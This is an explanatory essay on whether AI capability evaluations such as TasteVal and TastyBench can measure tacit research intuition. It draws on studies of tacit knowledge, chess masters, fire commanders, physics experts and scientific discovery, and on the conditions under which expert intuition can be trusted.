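# Can capability evaluations measure tacit expert intuition in open-ended search?

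## What are tacit intuition, open-ended search and capability evaluations?

Experienced researchers often sense which experiment, proof idea or direction is worth trying before they can explain why. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have studied this kind of judgement in people since the middle of the twentieth century, under names such as tacit knowledge and intuition. Capability evaluations test what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Several from 2025 and 2026 try to measure how well AI systems judge research options, in some cases against human experts. The interest is partly practical, because AI systems already do some of the research used to build better AI systems, and forecasts of how fast that research will go depend on how well the systems choose what to try.

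### Searching without a list of options

Suppose a researcher has to choose the training text for a small language model. This is a published sample task from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research judgement. The pool holds about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Mandarin down to 12 million in Zulu. The researcher may pick 500 million of them. Only a few settings of the training program can change, and the score is the model's average error in predicting clean text, with each language counting equally. The researcher has 40 hours on one graphics processor, enough for twenty experiments if a typical one takes two hours.

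Suppose she thinks of five ways to share the tokens among the languages, four ways to filter out spam and menus, three orders for the documents and four learning rates. That already makes 240 combinations, and she could add more options. Somebody else might use an existing model to grade every page for quality, or keep only the good paragraphs from bad pages. Jaffe and Sherburn's sample first experiment is much simpler. It gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, and filters nothing. For Zulu, this means going through the whole pool between four and five times. This run is unlikely to win, but it provides a baseline for measuring how much any later filter helps, so it may be the best use of the first two hours. The essay *You can't skip exploration* similarly describes taste in research as a learned feel for the value of information.

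In open-ended search, nobody has listed the options in advance, and the searcher cannot try most of them, so she must decide what to try and when to stop. Twenty experiments is a realistic number. In the TasteVal runs, the strongest AI models each proposed between 22 and 25 experiments, while the best human attempts averaged about 49.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard academic questions, each with a known, unambiguous solution that is easy to verify, so a computer can grade the answers. These questions differ from the nine-language task in having known answers, not in difficulty, since nobody knows the best 500 million tokens. A tester can still score the nine-language task, because the prediction error shows whether one selection beat another. Phan, Gatti and colleagues write that high accuracy on the exam "would not alone suggest autonomous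 research capabilities" (quoted in University of Sydney, 2026).

### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully state. The phrase goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The stock example is riding a bicycle. As Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), being able to ride does not mean being able to explain how you keep your balance.

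That paper also gives Polanyi's explanation of why people cannot put some of what they know into words. They can name what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of the things they rely on while attending to something else. For example, a researcher who watches the error fall during a training run attends to whether the run is worth continuing for another hour. She relies on small features of the curve that she may have no words for. Polanyi had scientific work in mind from the start. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* summarizes his view that informed guesses and hunches are part of exploration.

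The sociologist Harry Collins thought the term "tacit knowledge" conflated several things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. It stays unspoken because somebody is keeping a secret or because an expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. In his early fieldwork on scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, the TEA-laser, Collins found that much of what they had to pick up from one another in person was knowledge of this sort.

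Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do without the person being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Examples include the rules of a language and the knowledge a cyclist needs to ride in traffic. Collins also argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because the people who eat bread set that standard.

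Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He includes that qualification because a scientific explanation of social life might one day change the picture. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, and the researcher with 40 hours probably has some of each. A colleague may know that part of the Turkish text is corrupt and never have thought to mention it (relational). The researcher's manual skill matters little at a keyboard, though it would matter at a laboratory bench (somatic). Her sense of which result other researchers would find convincing comes from years among them (collective). This mixture complicates test design. A designer can write the fact about the Turkish text into the instructions, but it then no longer separates experts from beginners. Instructions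 can't supply the sense of what convinces a field, so a test of that sense needs the field's own judgments.

### Intuition as recognition

Unlike tacit knowledge, which is something a person has, intuition is an event in which a judgement comes to mind without awareness of the cues behind it. Herbert Simon, who worked in both psychology and early AI, proposed in 1992 that a cue in the situation calls up what the expert has learned before, and the answer comes with it. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he concluded. Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein, who had spent his documenting its successes, both endorsed this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They apply it to skilled intuition, meaning the recognition of patterns learned from experience. Unskilled hunches also come to mind without effort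 and feel much the same.

If Simon is right that intuition is recognition, it can in principle be measured, because the expert must be responding to cues that an investigator could specify even if the expert cannot. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew, but researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and identified the cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The blood test shows whether the nurse was right, without any account of her thinking, while the interviews help identify what she was responding to. An investigator could also alter one cue at a time to see whether the judgement changes.

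It is less obvious that recognition can cover a search for something new, since nobody can recognise an experiment that no one has run. Kahneman and Klein answer that creative intuitions also consist of finding valid patterns in memory, which a few people do much better than the rest. They cite a creativity test that asks for a word associated with three others. Few people quickly find the word that links "dive", "light" and "rocket", yet everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. The test shows that recognition can produce a combination the person has not met before. The analogy is limited, however, because hearing the answer to the word puzzle is enough to confirm it, whereas a proposed experiment may look excellent to everyone and still fail.

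Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which describes how experts choose under pressure, builds on the same idea. Whether an intuition deserves trust depends on whether the situation offers valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them.

### The parts of research taste

AI researchers tend to speak of "research taste" rather than intuition. Jaffe and Sherburn define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. In the nine-language case, someone else has picked the problem, so the researcher doesn't have to judge whether small multilingual models are worth studying. She designs experiments when she chooses to start with the equal-share run and when she decides what to try next. She interprets results when a filter lowers the error slightly and she has to decide whether it works or she got lucky with one run. Jaffe and Sherburn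 measure only designing and interpreting, which they call experimental taste.

Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, draw nearly the same distinction. They call the choice of problem "strategic" taste and the design and analysis of experiments "tactical" taste. Strategic taste also includes noticing that an odd result deserves investigation, which in practice happens while analysing experiments, so the two categories overlap. They leave open whether a person or model with one kind of taste tends to have the other. This matters because a test of experimental taste supports conclusions about the choice of problems only if the two go together.

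The two definitions also differ in whether they include intuition. Mahajan and colleagues define research taste as a "set of intuitions and good judgment" that guides decisions with no obvious route to the right answer. Jaffe and Sherburn define it as a list of things a researcher can do well, and intuition is not on the list.

### What a score stands for

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do in ordinary use. The system may be a model that answers a single question, or an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as code execution or web search. To interpret a score, testers often compare it with an expert baseline, the performance of skilled people on the same task. Every test also needs an answer key, meaning whatever counts as the right judgement. In research, that might be a measured outcome,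 the preferences of experts, or what scientists later published or cited.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Nobody observes the reasoning ability directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

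A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score may correctly count its right answers but be a poor guide to how it handles the same mathematics with larger numbers. TastyBench has a similar problem in a setting closer to research. Its answer key is the speed at which papers gathered citations, which anyone can count, but Mahajan and colleagues themselves suspect that this partly reflects how much computing power a team had or how famous its authors were. A model that predicted citations well might have good taste in projects, or it might only be good at recognizing famous authors.

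An ability can't be measured directly, as height can. To check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends two checks that the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl set out in 1955. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to think the benchmarks measure mathematics in particular.

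The second check is hard to pass for research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn report that models' TasteVal scores closely track the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. A trend line with one bend fits with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Taste may grow with general ability, or the test may largely measure general ability. The correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the models span three years in which AI systems improved at nearly everything. Two models with equal general scores but clearly different taste would be more informative.

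### Results and process

Suppose an AI system does very well on the nine-language task. It may have recognised promising experiments at once, as the nurse recognised the sick infant. It may also have reasoned its way to each one, or found good ones by trying many quick ones. Only the first is intuition, so a test can measure the results of good judgement without showing that the judgement was intuitive.

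TasteVal illustrates the gap because it scores only results. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the best human attempt takes 40 hours to reach a given error and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would abandon a run. Such explicit reasoning is nearly the opposite of tacit intuition, but computing time saved by either raises the multiplier in the same way.

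Evidence about process takes more work to gather. A tester could limit the time for deliberation, ask for reasons afterwards, and check whether someone following those reasons would make the same choices. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a related comparison between how well a model predicts people's shared preferences when it learns from examples and when it has only criteria stated in words. They call the difference a "gap" rather than tacit knowledge, and say they have ruled out competing explanations without positively establishing that tacit knowledge is the cause.

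Collins would raise a more basic objection. He grants that machines can do things, but says we should not speak of them as having knowledge, because they do not share our social and intentional life. On that view, no test score could show that an AI system has tacit knowledge, however the system made its choices. But Collins also holds that a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride it, whether or not he knows how he does it, which is a standard based only on performance. He admits there is "something not quite squared-away" in treating knowledge as a kind of stuff while allowing only humans to have it. The performance standard seems more useful for measurement, as long as nobody takes good performance as proof of a particular inner process.

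Forecasters may need only the results. If an AI system finds in 20 hours what a laboratory's best people find in 40, the laboratory will move faster whether or not the system has hunches, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose computing time as their unit so that forecasters could use the number directly. How the system gets its results starts to matter when a forecast covers conditions that differ from the test's. Two systems could get the same multiplier on a 40-hour task, one because it recognised good experiments early and the other because it made many quick attempts. On a project where a single attempt takes a month, the second would probably lose most of its advantage.

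## How do experts decide what to try next?

### What chess masters see

A chess player choosing a move faces a small version of the search problem. The rules determine the legal moves, but each one allows many replies. Nobody can follow more than a few lines of play very far, so the player has to decide which moves are worth considering.

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. Chase and Simon (1973) recount in *Perception in Chess* that he found no large differences in how many moves they considered, how far ahead they looked or how they organised the search. Masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer. But they were very good at coming up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Kahneman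 and Klein add that mediocre players often did not consider the best moves at all, so careful analysis could not help them choose those moves. According to de Groot, Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

If much of the difference between stronger and weaker players arises in the first few seconds, it should show up in a test that gives them only that long to look at a position. De Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares. Scores dropped sharply below master level.

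William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated this test with three players: a master, a Class A player (a strong club player) and a beginner. They took twenty positions from chess books and magazines, ten from the middle of a game, with 24 to 26 pieces, and ten from the endgame, with 12 to 15. They made eight more by randomly scattering the pieces from real positions. A player looked at a board for five seconds, rebuilt what he could, and looked again if he had made mistakes.

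After one look at a real middle-game position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. In endgames they placed about eight, seven and four. On the scrambled boards playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory. He also did much worse than de Groot's masters, which Chase and Simon attributed to the positions they had chosen. Some came from games between weaker players, and others were taken midway through an exchange of pieces. The master complained that such positions looked "unreasonable". On nine calmer positions from a book of puzzles, he placed 81% of the pieces, against 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner.

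Chase and Simon explain the results by proposing that masters remember pieces in familiar groups, which they call chunks. A person can hold only about five items in memory at once, but a master's item may be a chunk of four or five pieces, so five such chunks cover twenty pieces or more. Scattering the pieces breaks up the chunks, and the master then has to remember single pieces like everybody else. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance, so Chase and Simon treated longer pauses as boundaries between chunks, in both copying and recall.

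According to Kahneman and Klein, Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that strong players need about a decade of serious play to acquire them. Their experiment had only one master, so it is weak support for general claims. Later experiments found that strong players usually keep a small advantage in recall even on scrambled boards. Chase and Simon also inferred that the rapid perception that helps players remember a position produces good moves, but they measured only how many pieces the players remembered.

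### One option at a time

The officer in charge at a fire has no list of legal moves and often has less than a minute to decide. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 challenging incidents. Each officer first told the story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked about every point at which he could have acted differently. They identified 156 of these decision points, and the officers had made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

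At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised the kind of situation he was in and knew what to do, without being aware of any alternative. He had to construct a new course of action at 11, and weighed options against each other at only 18 (the study's discussion section gives 16). Many of the officers said they had not been making decisions at all. Klein and his colleagues had expected the officers to save time by comparing just two options. They had considered this hypothesis radical, but it still overestimated how often the officers compared options.

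The fire commanders also didn't usually decide what to do by recalling a particular past fire. The interviewers asked specifically about this and found three cases in which a particular memory played a part. In one, a commander saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back. Klein and his colleagues suggest that after hundreds of house fires, the separate memories merge into a general type.

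The recognition-primed decision model summarises these findings. The commander first recognises the situation as a familiar type. Recognising the type gives him the goals that make sense, the cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next, and a usual response with one or two alternatives. He then imagines carrying out the usual response in the present case. If it works in his imagination, he orders it. If he foresees a problem, he tries to modify the response, and if he cannot fix it, he imagines the next one. In the simplest cases, the situation matches the type so well that he acts without imagining the response first.

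One of the rescues shows nearly every step. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the metal supports of a road sign at a highway overpass while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected it. A second standard device, a strap, had the same fault. He looked for another way to use the strap but found none simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could be buckled from behind. He had considered four options in under a minute, without comparing any of them with each other.

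The belt was a poor choice. It was designed to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists. He had stopped at the first option that seemed workable, and he had never thought of a rope because firefighters no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool.

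Settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best, which Simon called satisficing, makes sense when time is very short. It suits a researcher less well if she has 40 hours and her score depends on how good her final choice is. She has time to compare several ideas before using two hours of computing time on one, so the model probably describes how ideas come to her better than how she should choose among them.

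Recognition also helps experts notice when a situation stops fitting the pattern they expect. One fire officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back, and sprayed it. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do in a house fire. A researcher may be doing something similar when she distrusts a training run because two measurements that usually move together have diverged. She can recognize that as unusual only if she knows how such runs usually go.

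### Where the model is weak

The evidence for the model is mostly what people said afterwards. Most of the incidents were less than a year old, but a few went back more than five years. People also often misreport their own thinking, even when they remember events well. The interviewers had to decide what counted as a decision point. When an officer saw no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. They had no formal check on whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way.

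The order of the interviewers' questions lends the model some support. They probed first for deliberate comparison and looked for other descriptions only when they found none, so an officer eager to please would have reported comparing options. The officers insisted that they had not. Klein and his colleagues still offered their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. They studied how the officers decided rather than how well, so the figure of 127 does not indicate how many of those immediate responses were good.

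In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) tested the prediction that the first option an experienced person thinks of is usually a reasonable one. They had chess players think aloud while choosing moves, whose quality others could judge. The first moves the players considered were much better than moves chosen at random from the legal ones. This supports the prediction, although most legal moves in a typical position are poor, so doing better than chance is easy. A stricter test would compare experts' first ideas with those of less experienced people who know the rules.

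The model also depends on the expert having seen enough similar situations. In one fire in the study, an oil tank ruptured and ignited at a pumping station that had no water and very little foam. Crews came from six small towns, and none of them had ever fought anything like it. The chiefs argued for two days about what to do, then took the third day off to plan. The fire lasted a week, and they got it under control largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. The chiefs either compared options or had to construct a new one at more than half of the 22 decision points from this fire, against about one in eight at the other fires.

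Research is partly familiar, like the house fire, and partly new, like the pumping station. A researcher who has trained many small language models will recognize much of the nine-language task, such as the shape of an error curve or the kinds of junk in web text, but she has probably never divided 500 million tokens among these particular languages. How much recognition helps her depends on whether the familiar parts are the ones that matter, which we cannot tell from studies of firefighters.

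### Sorting problems by how to solve them

Psychologists have also compared experts with beginners on work closer to science. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser tested eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each student sorted 24 cards, each with a mechanics problem from a standard textbook, into groups of problems they would solve in similar ways. They could not use pencil or paper.

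The doctoral students and the undergraduates made about the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average), and each group's second sort nearly matched its first, but the two groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that looked nothing alike. Six of the eight paired two problems because conservation of energy solves both, and six paired two others because Newton's second law does. The two groups shared only five of the 20 categories that more than one person in a group used.

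The doctoral students were also slower, taking about 45 seconds per problem against 30, although they should have been faster if expertise were just quicker recognition. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser raise the possibility that the students had to work further into each problem before they could tell which principle governed it. In a later study in the same paper, two physicists who had often taught mechanics and two novices read problems aloud and said what basic approach they would take. One of the physicists named a candidate principle after reading, on average, the first fifth of a problem. She then used the rest to confirm or reject it. This resembles the fire commander's procedure, except that the physicist sometimes held several candidates in mind at once.

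The physicists cited cues that the text did not state, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of outside forces, while the undergraduates mentioned springs, friction and gravity. Yet when Chi and her colleagues asked eight more novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that told them how hard a problem was, the experts nearly always circled a subset of the words the novices circled. Both groups found the useful words, but the experts knew what followed from them. One physicist, for instance, could take a phrase about something that starts moving and eventually stops as a sign that conservation of momentum might apply.

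Recognising the type of a textbook problem nearly amounts to knowing the method, because a handful of laws covers the whole course and the author has chosen each problem to fit one of them. Research problems are not chosen this way. In the nine-language task, a researcher might recognise that the real difficulty is how often to repeat scarce text, rather than the nine languages themselves. That would help her think of useful experiments, but she would still not know how many repetitions are too many.

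### Searching for hypotheses and experiments

When the method is not known in advance, a scientist has to work out both what to test and how to test it. David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar described this as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. In their account, scientists use hypotheses to choose experiments, and the results can lead to hypotheses that nobody had thought of.

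Dunbar and Klahr developed this account with a toy, a six-wheeled robot tank. In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (1988), they taught people to program it by pressing keys, for example to go forward five feet, turn, pause and fire its cannon twice. Once people had mastered the basic commands, they had to work out what another key, marked RPT, did by writing programs of up to sixteen instructions and watching the tank carry them out. The number entered after RPT sets how many of the preceding instructions the tank runs again. Most people first think it sets how many times to repeat something. No adjustment of that idea leads to the right answer, because the number plays a different role.

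Nineteen of 20 adults succeeded. Those whom Dunbar and Klahr call theorists searched their memory for a different hypothesis and then tested it. Those they call experimenters ran programs without a definite hypothesis until they could form one from the results. In a second study, ten adults had to list every hypothesis they could think of before touching the robot. Those who had not listed the right one found it later only by generalising from experimental results.

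Only two of 22 pupils from the third to the sixth grade discovered the rule in the same task, though 14 said they were certain they had. The pupils understood that they should make the robot do things and watch, but they rarely gave up their first idea of what the number meant or checked a new hypothesis against results they already had.

The two spaces help explain why the equal-share run in the nine-language task can be worth its two hours, because the run helps in finding out why errors are high. A test that scores only the final error rewards such a run indirectly, through the better choices it makes possible later. The second study also shows that a person's first list of ideas can be a poor guide to what she will eventually find. A tester who asked only for a list of promising hypotheses would have marked down people who went on to solve the problem.

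*A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) adds two more searches, one for ways to represent the data and one for experimental paradigms, the general kinds of experiment to run. The robot task hardly needed either, because the keypad limited what participants could do and the results were easy to see. Working scientists often have to find a good way to plot or measure something before any hypothesis about it makes sense.

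### Psychologists designing experiments

In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) gave scientists a question that was still open in their own discipline. They had to find out why people remember material better when they spread out their practice, which is known as the spacing effect. One theory is that each practice session ties the memory to the surroundings in which it takes place. Spacing the sessions ties the memory to more varied surroundings, so one of them is more likely to match those at the test. The other theory is that the mind adjusts how fast it forgets a piece of information to how often that information tends to come up.

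Four of the participants were professors who studied memory. Six were professors of social or developmental psychology with equally strong publication records but little or no work on memory. The other 30 were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Schunn and Anderson split the undergraduates at the median score on a mathematics test to check whether general ability could explain the results. Everyone used a program that simulated a psychology laboratory. They could set six variables, such as the gap between practice sessions, the delay before the test and the type of test, which allowed almost 400,000 combinations. They had to predict each result before seeing it, and could keep running experiments until they had an answer or 40 minutes had passed.

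| | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Students, higher maths scores (14) | Students, lower maths scores (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments run, on average | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking general rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment with nearly all scores very high or very low | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
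| Correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

Both groups of professors used the theories to decide what to test, starting with their first experiment. Many of the students varied things without using the theories, and they tended to begin with the variable at the top left of the screen. All the professors cited results for their conclusions, while more than a third of the students relied on personal opinion alone for at least one theory. Better mathematics scores made little difference overall.

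The memory researchers differed from the other psychologists mainly in which experiments they chose. They ran fewer, more complicated experiments. They varied the type of memory test more often, because they knew that many effects in their field depend on it, and they always kept the gap between sessions in the same range as the delay before the test, where one of the theories makes an important prediction. All four memory researchers correctly rejected the theory about surroundings, which far fewer people in the other groups did. The expert groups had only four and six people, so the evidence for several of these differences is weak. Schunn and Anderson marked differences as notable at p < 0.2, much looser than the usual 0.05, and explained that a stricter threshold would have hidden real differences between such small groups.

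They also summarise an earlier study, in which Jan Maarten Schraagen asked psychologists and students in 1993 to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other fields worked as systematically as specialists in taste and smell, but other specialists judged the specialists' designs to be much better. The outsiders' designs were logical but would probably have failed for practical reasons. The specialists' sense of what will work in practice is the closest thing in these studies to what AI researchers mean by experimental taste.

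Schunn and Anderson argue that expertise in science cannot rest mainly on recognition, because a discovery is by definition new to the expert, whereas chess players and students of mechanics keep meeting variants of positions or problems they know. Their view also differs from that of the National Academies' *How People Learn* (2000), which attributes the difference between experts and novices to experts' extensive knowledge of their field, which affects what they notice, and not to general strategies. In the memory task, however, general strategies separated professors from students very clearly.

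Their argument is strong against the idea that a scientist recognises whole solutions, but weaker against the idea that she recognises parts of a problem. A memory researcher who thinks at once of varying the type of test has often seen results depend on it, even if nobody has run this particular experiment. Both processes were probably at work, and the study was not designed to tell them apart, since it recorded what people chose and said but not which cues prompted each idea.

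The distinction between general and specialised skill also doesn't match the one between knowledge people can state and tacit knowledge. Schunn and Anderson wrote all the skills they studied as short rules, such as keeping the same value for any variable you are not studying. They suspect that scientists often follow such rules without being aware of it, but once a rule is written down, a student or an AI system can follow it too. Such rules are what Harry Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words if they made the effort. If these rules accounted for most of the score on a test, the test would measure something useful, but not the part of judgement that people struggle to state even when they try.

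### From proxies to representative tasks

Recalling chess positions and sorting physics problems are easy to score and separate experts from beginners, but they are only indirect measures of skill at playing chess and solving physics problems. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, call sorting one of several "proxy predictors" of expertise in solving problems. A proxy works as long as the people tested acquired the proxy skill in the usual way. A student could learn to sort by physical principle in an afternoon without becoming much better at physics, and someone could practise recalling chess positions without playing any better. The risk of a misleading result is greater with AI systems, because their training may have given them the proxy skill without the experience that people normally gain with it.

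In 1991 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Jacqui Smith recommended starting instead with tasks that represent what experts in the field actually do, that everyone can attempt under the same conditions, and on which experts reliably do better than others. The tester should ask how experts do better only after finding such tasks. In chess the obvious choice is the task de Groot began with, finding the best move in an unfamiliar position. The recall test came second, to explain a difference that players' moves and tournament results had already established.

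The equivalent for a researcher would be a real project stopped partway through. She would receive the question, the data, the results so far, including the failures, and a fixed budget for further experiments. The project would have to be new to everyone taking the test. She would describe her next experiment in her own words, since choosing from a menu would remove much of the difficulty. Even in Schunn and Anderson's laboratory, which had 400,000 settings, people didn't have to think of the six variables themselves. Someone would then run the experiment, and she would interpret the result and either propose another or stop. Her score would depend on what she had found by the end, such as a lower error or a correct explanation, not on how sensible each step looked.

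One project would not be enough to judge the person who proposed it, because a weak idea sometimes works by luck. A chess tester can use dozens of positions in an afternoon, but a dozen research projects could take each participant months. Testers will therefore be tempted to shorten the projects, and short projects leave out decisions that matter in long ones, such as whether to abandon a line of work after several weeks of poor results.

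The tester would also need to show that experience helps. A good way to do this is to compare Schunn and Anderson's three kinds of participant (specialists, capable researchers from a neighbouring field, and bright beginners), giving them all the same budget and help with the practical work. If the neighbouring researchers do as well as the specialists, the task mainly measures general research method. If the specialists do better, the tester can give the others a written summary of the relevant facts and see how much of the specialists' advantage remains. The nine-language task already has a real outcome, a fixed budget and no list of options. It would count as a representative task in Ericsson and Smith's sense if people who had trained many language models reliably reached a lower error than able newcomers with the same 40 hours.

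## When can expert intuition be trusted, and does research meet the conditions?

Experience does not always make people better at a task. Fireground commanders seem to gain a great deal from it, but psychologists have found professions in which people with decades of practice judge hardly better than beginners, though they often feel just as sure of themselves. Anyone who wants to hold an AI system to the standard of experienced researchers needs to know whether experience improves judgment in research as it seems to in firefighting.

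### A sceptic and an admirer

Kahneman and Klein approached expert intuition from opposite sides. Klein belonged to a school called naturalistic decision making, whose members study experienced people at work to find out what they notice. Kahneman belonged to the "heuristics and biases" school, whose members mostly run experiments that expose errors of intuition. That school's scepticism goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

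Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching a candidate in field tests and interviewing him, Kahneman felt he knew the man and could tell how he would do in training and combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

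The two schools also measured expertise differently. Klein's colleagues usually counted people as experts if their peers did, and used the best practitioners as the standard. Kahneman's colleagues preferred to compare a professional with the best possible formula based on the same information. A clinician can easily do better than novices and still do worse than the formula, so both schools could cite the same clinician as support for their views.

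### Valid cues and enough practice

After several years of discussion, Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them.

Environment validity is how stable the relationship is between observable cues and what happens next. A burning building very probably shows early signs before it collapses. Public information gives almost no sign of where a single stock's price will go, because if it showed that the price would rise, buyers would already have pushed it up.

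An environment can be valid and still uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because the odds are stable, so a player who learns to recognise favourable bets will win more over many hands, even though the right bet often loses. Research might work the same way. Even if most experiments fail, an experienced researcher could still be better than others at picking the ones with good odds.

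Weather forecasters show how good feedback can improve judgment. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90%. People in general are typically right about 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of a prediction. Forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and they keep making predictions for years. Larrick and Feiler compare ideal learning conditions to a video game, which has regular rules, clear and immediate results, and consequences for failure so minor that players try things out.

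The first condition is hard to apply because someone has to establish how valid an environment is. Kahneman and Klein discuss Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible. But the specialists could also have failed because their feedback was slow and ambiguous, even if useful cues existed. If we call an environment valid whenever its experts do well, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Testing it requires a separate measure of validity, such as how accurately the best available formula predicts the outcome. That measure gives only a minimum, since someone may later find a better formula.

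### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein write that no inner signal distinguishes wrong intuitive answers from skilled ones. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would show that it costs 5 cents, but about half of the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

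Confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together rather than how good it is. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can therefore make a person very confident. For example, a researcher may hear from three colleagues that a filter improves training data without realising that all three read it in the same paper. Klein, who admires intuition, told McKinsey Quarterly that a gut feeling is an important piece of data, but that people should never act on it without deliberately checking it.

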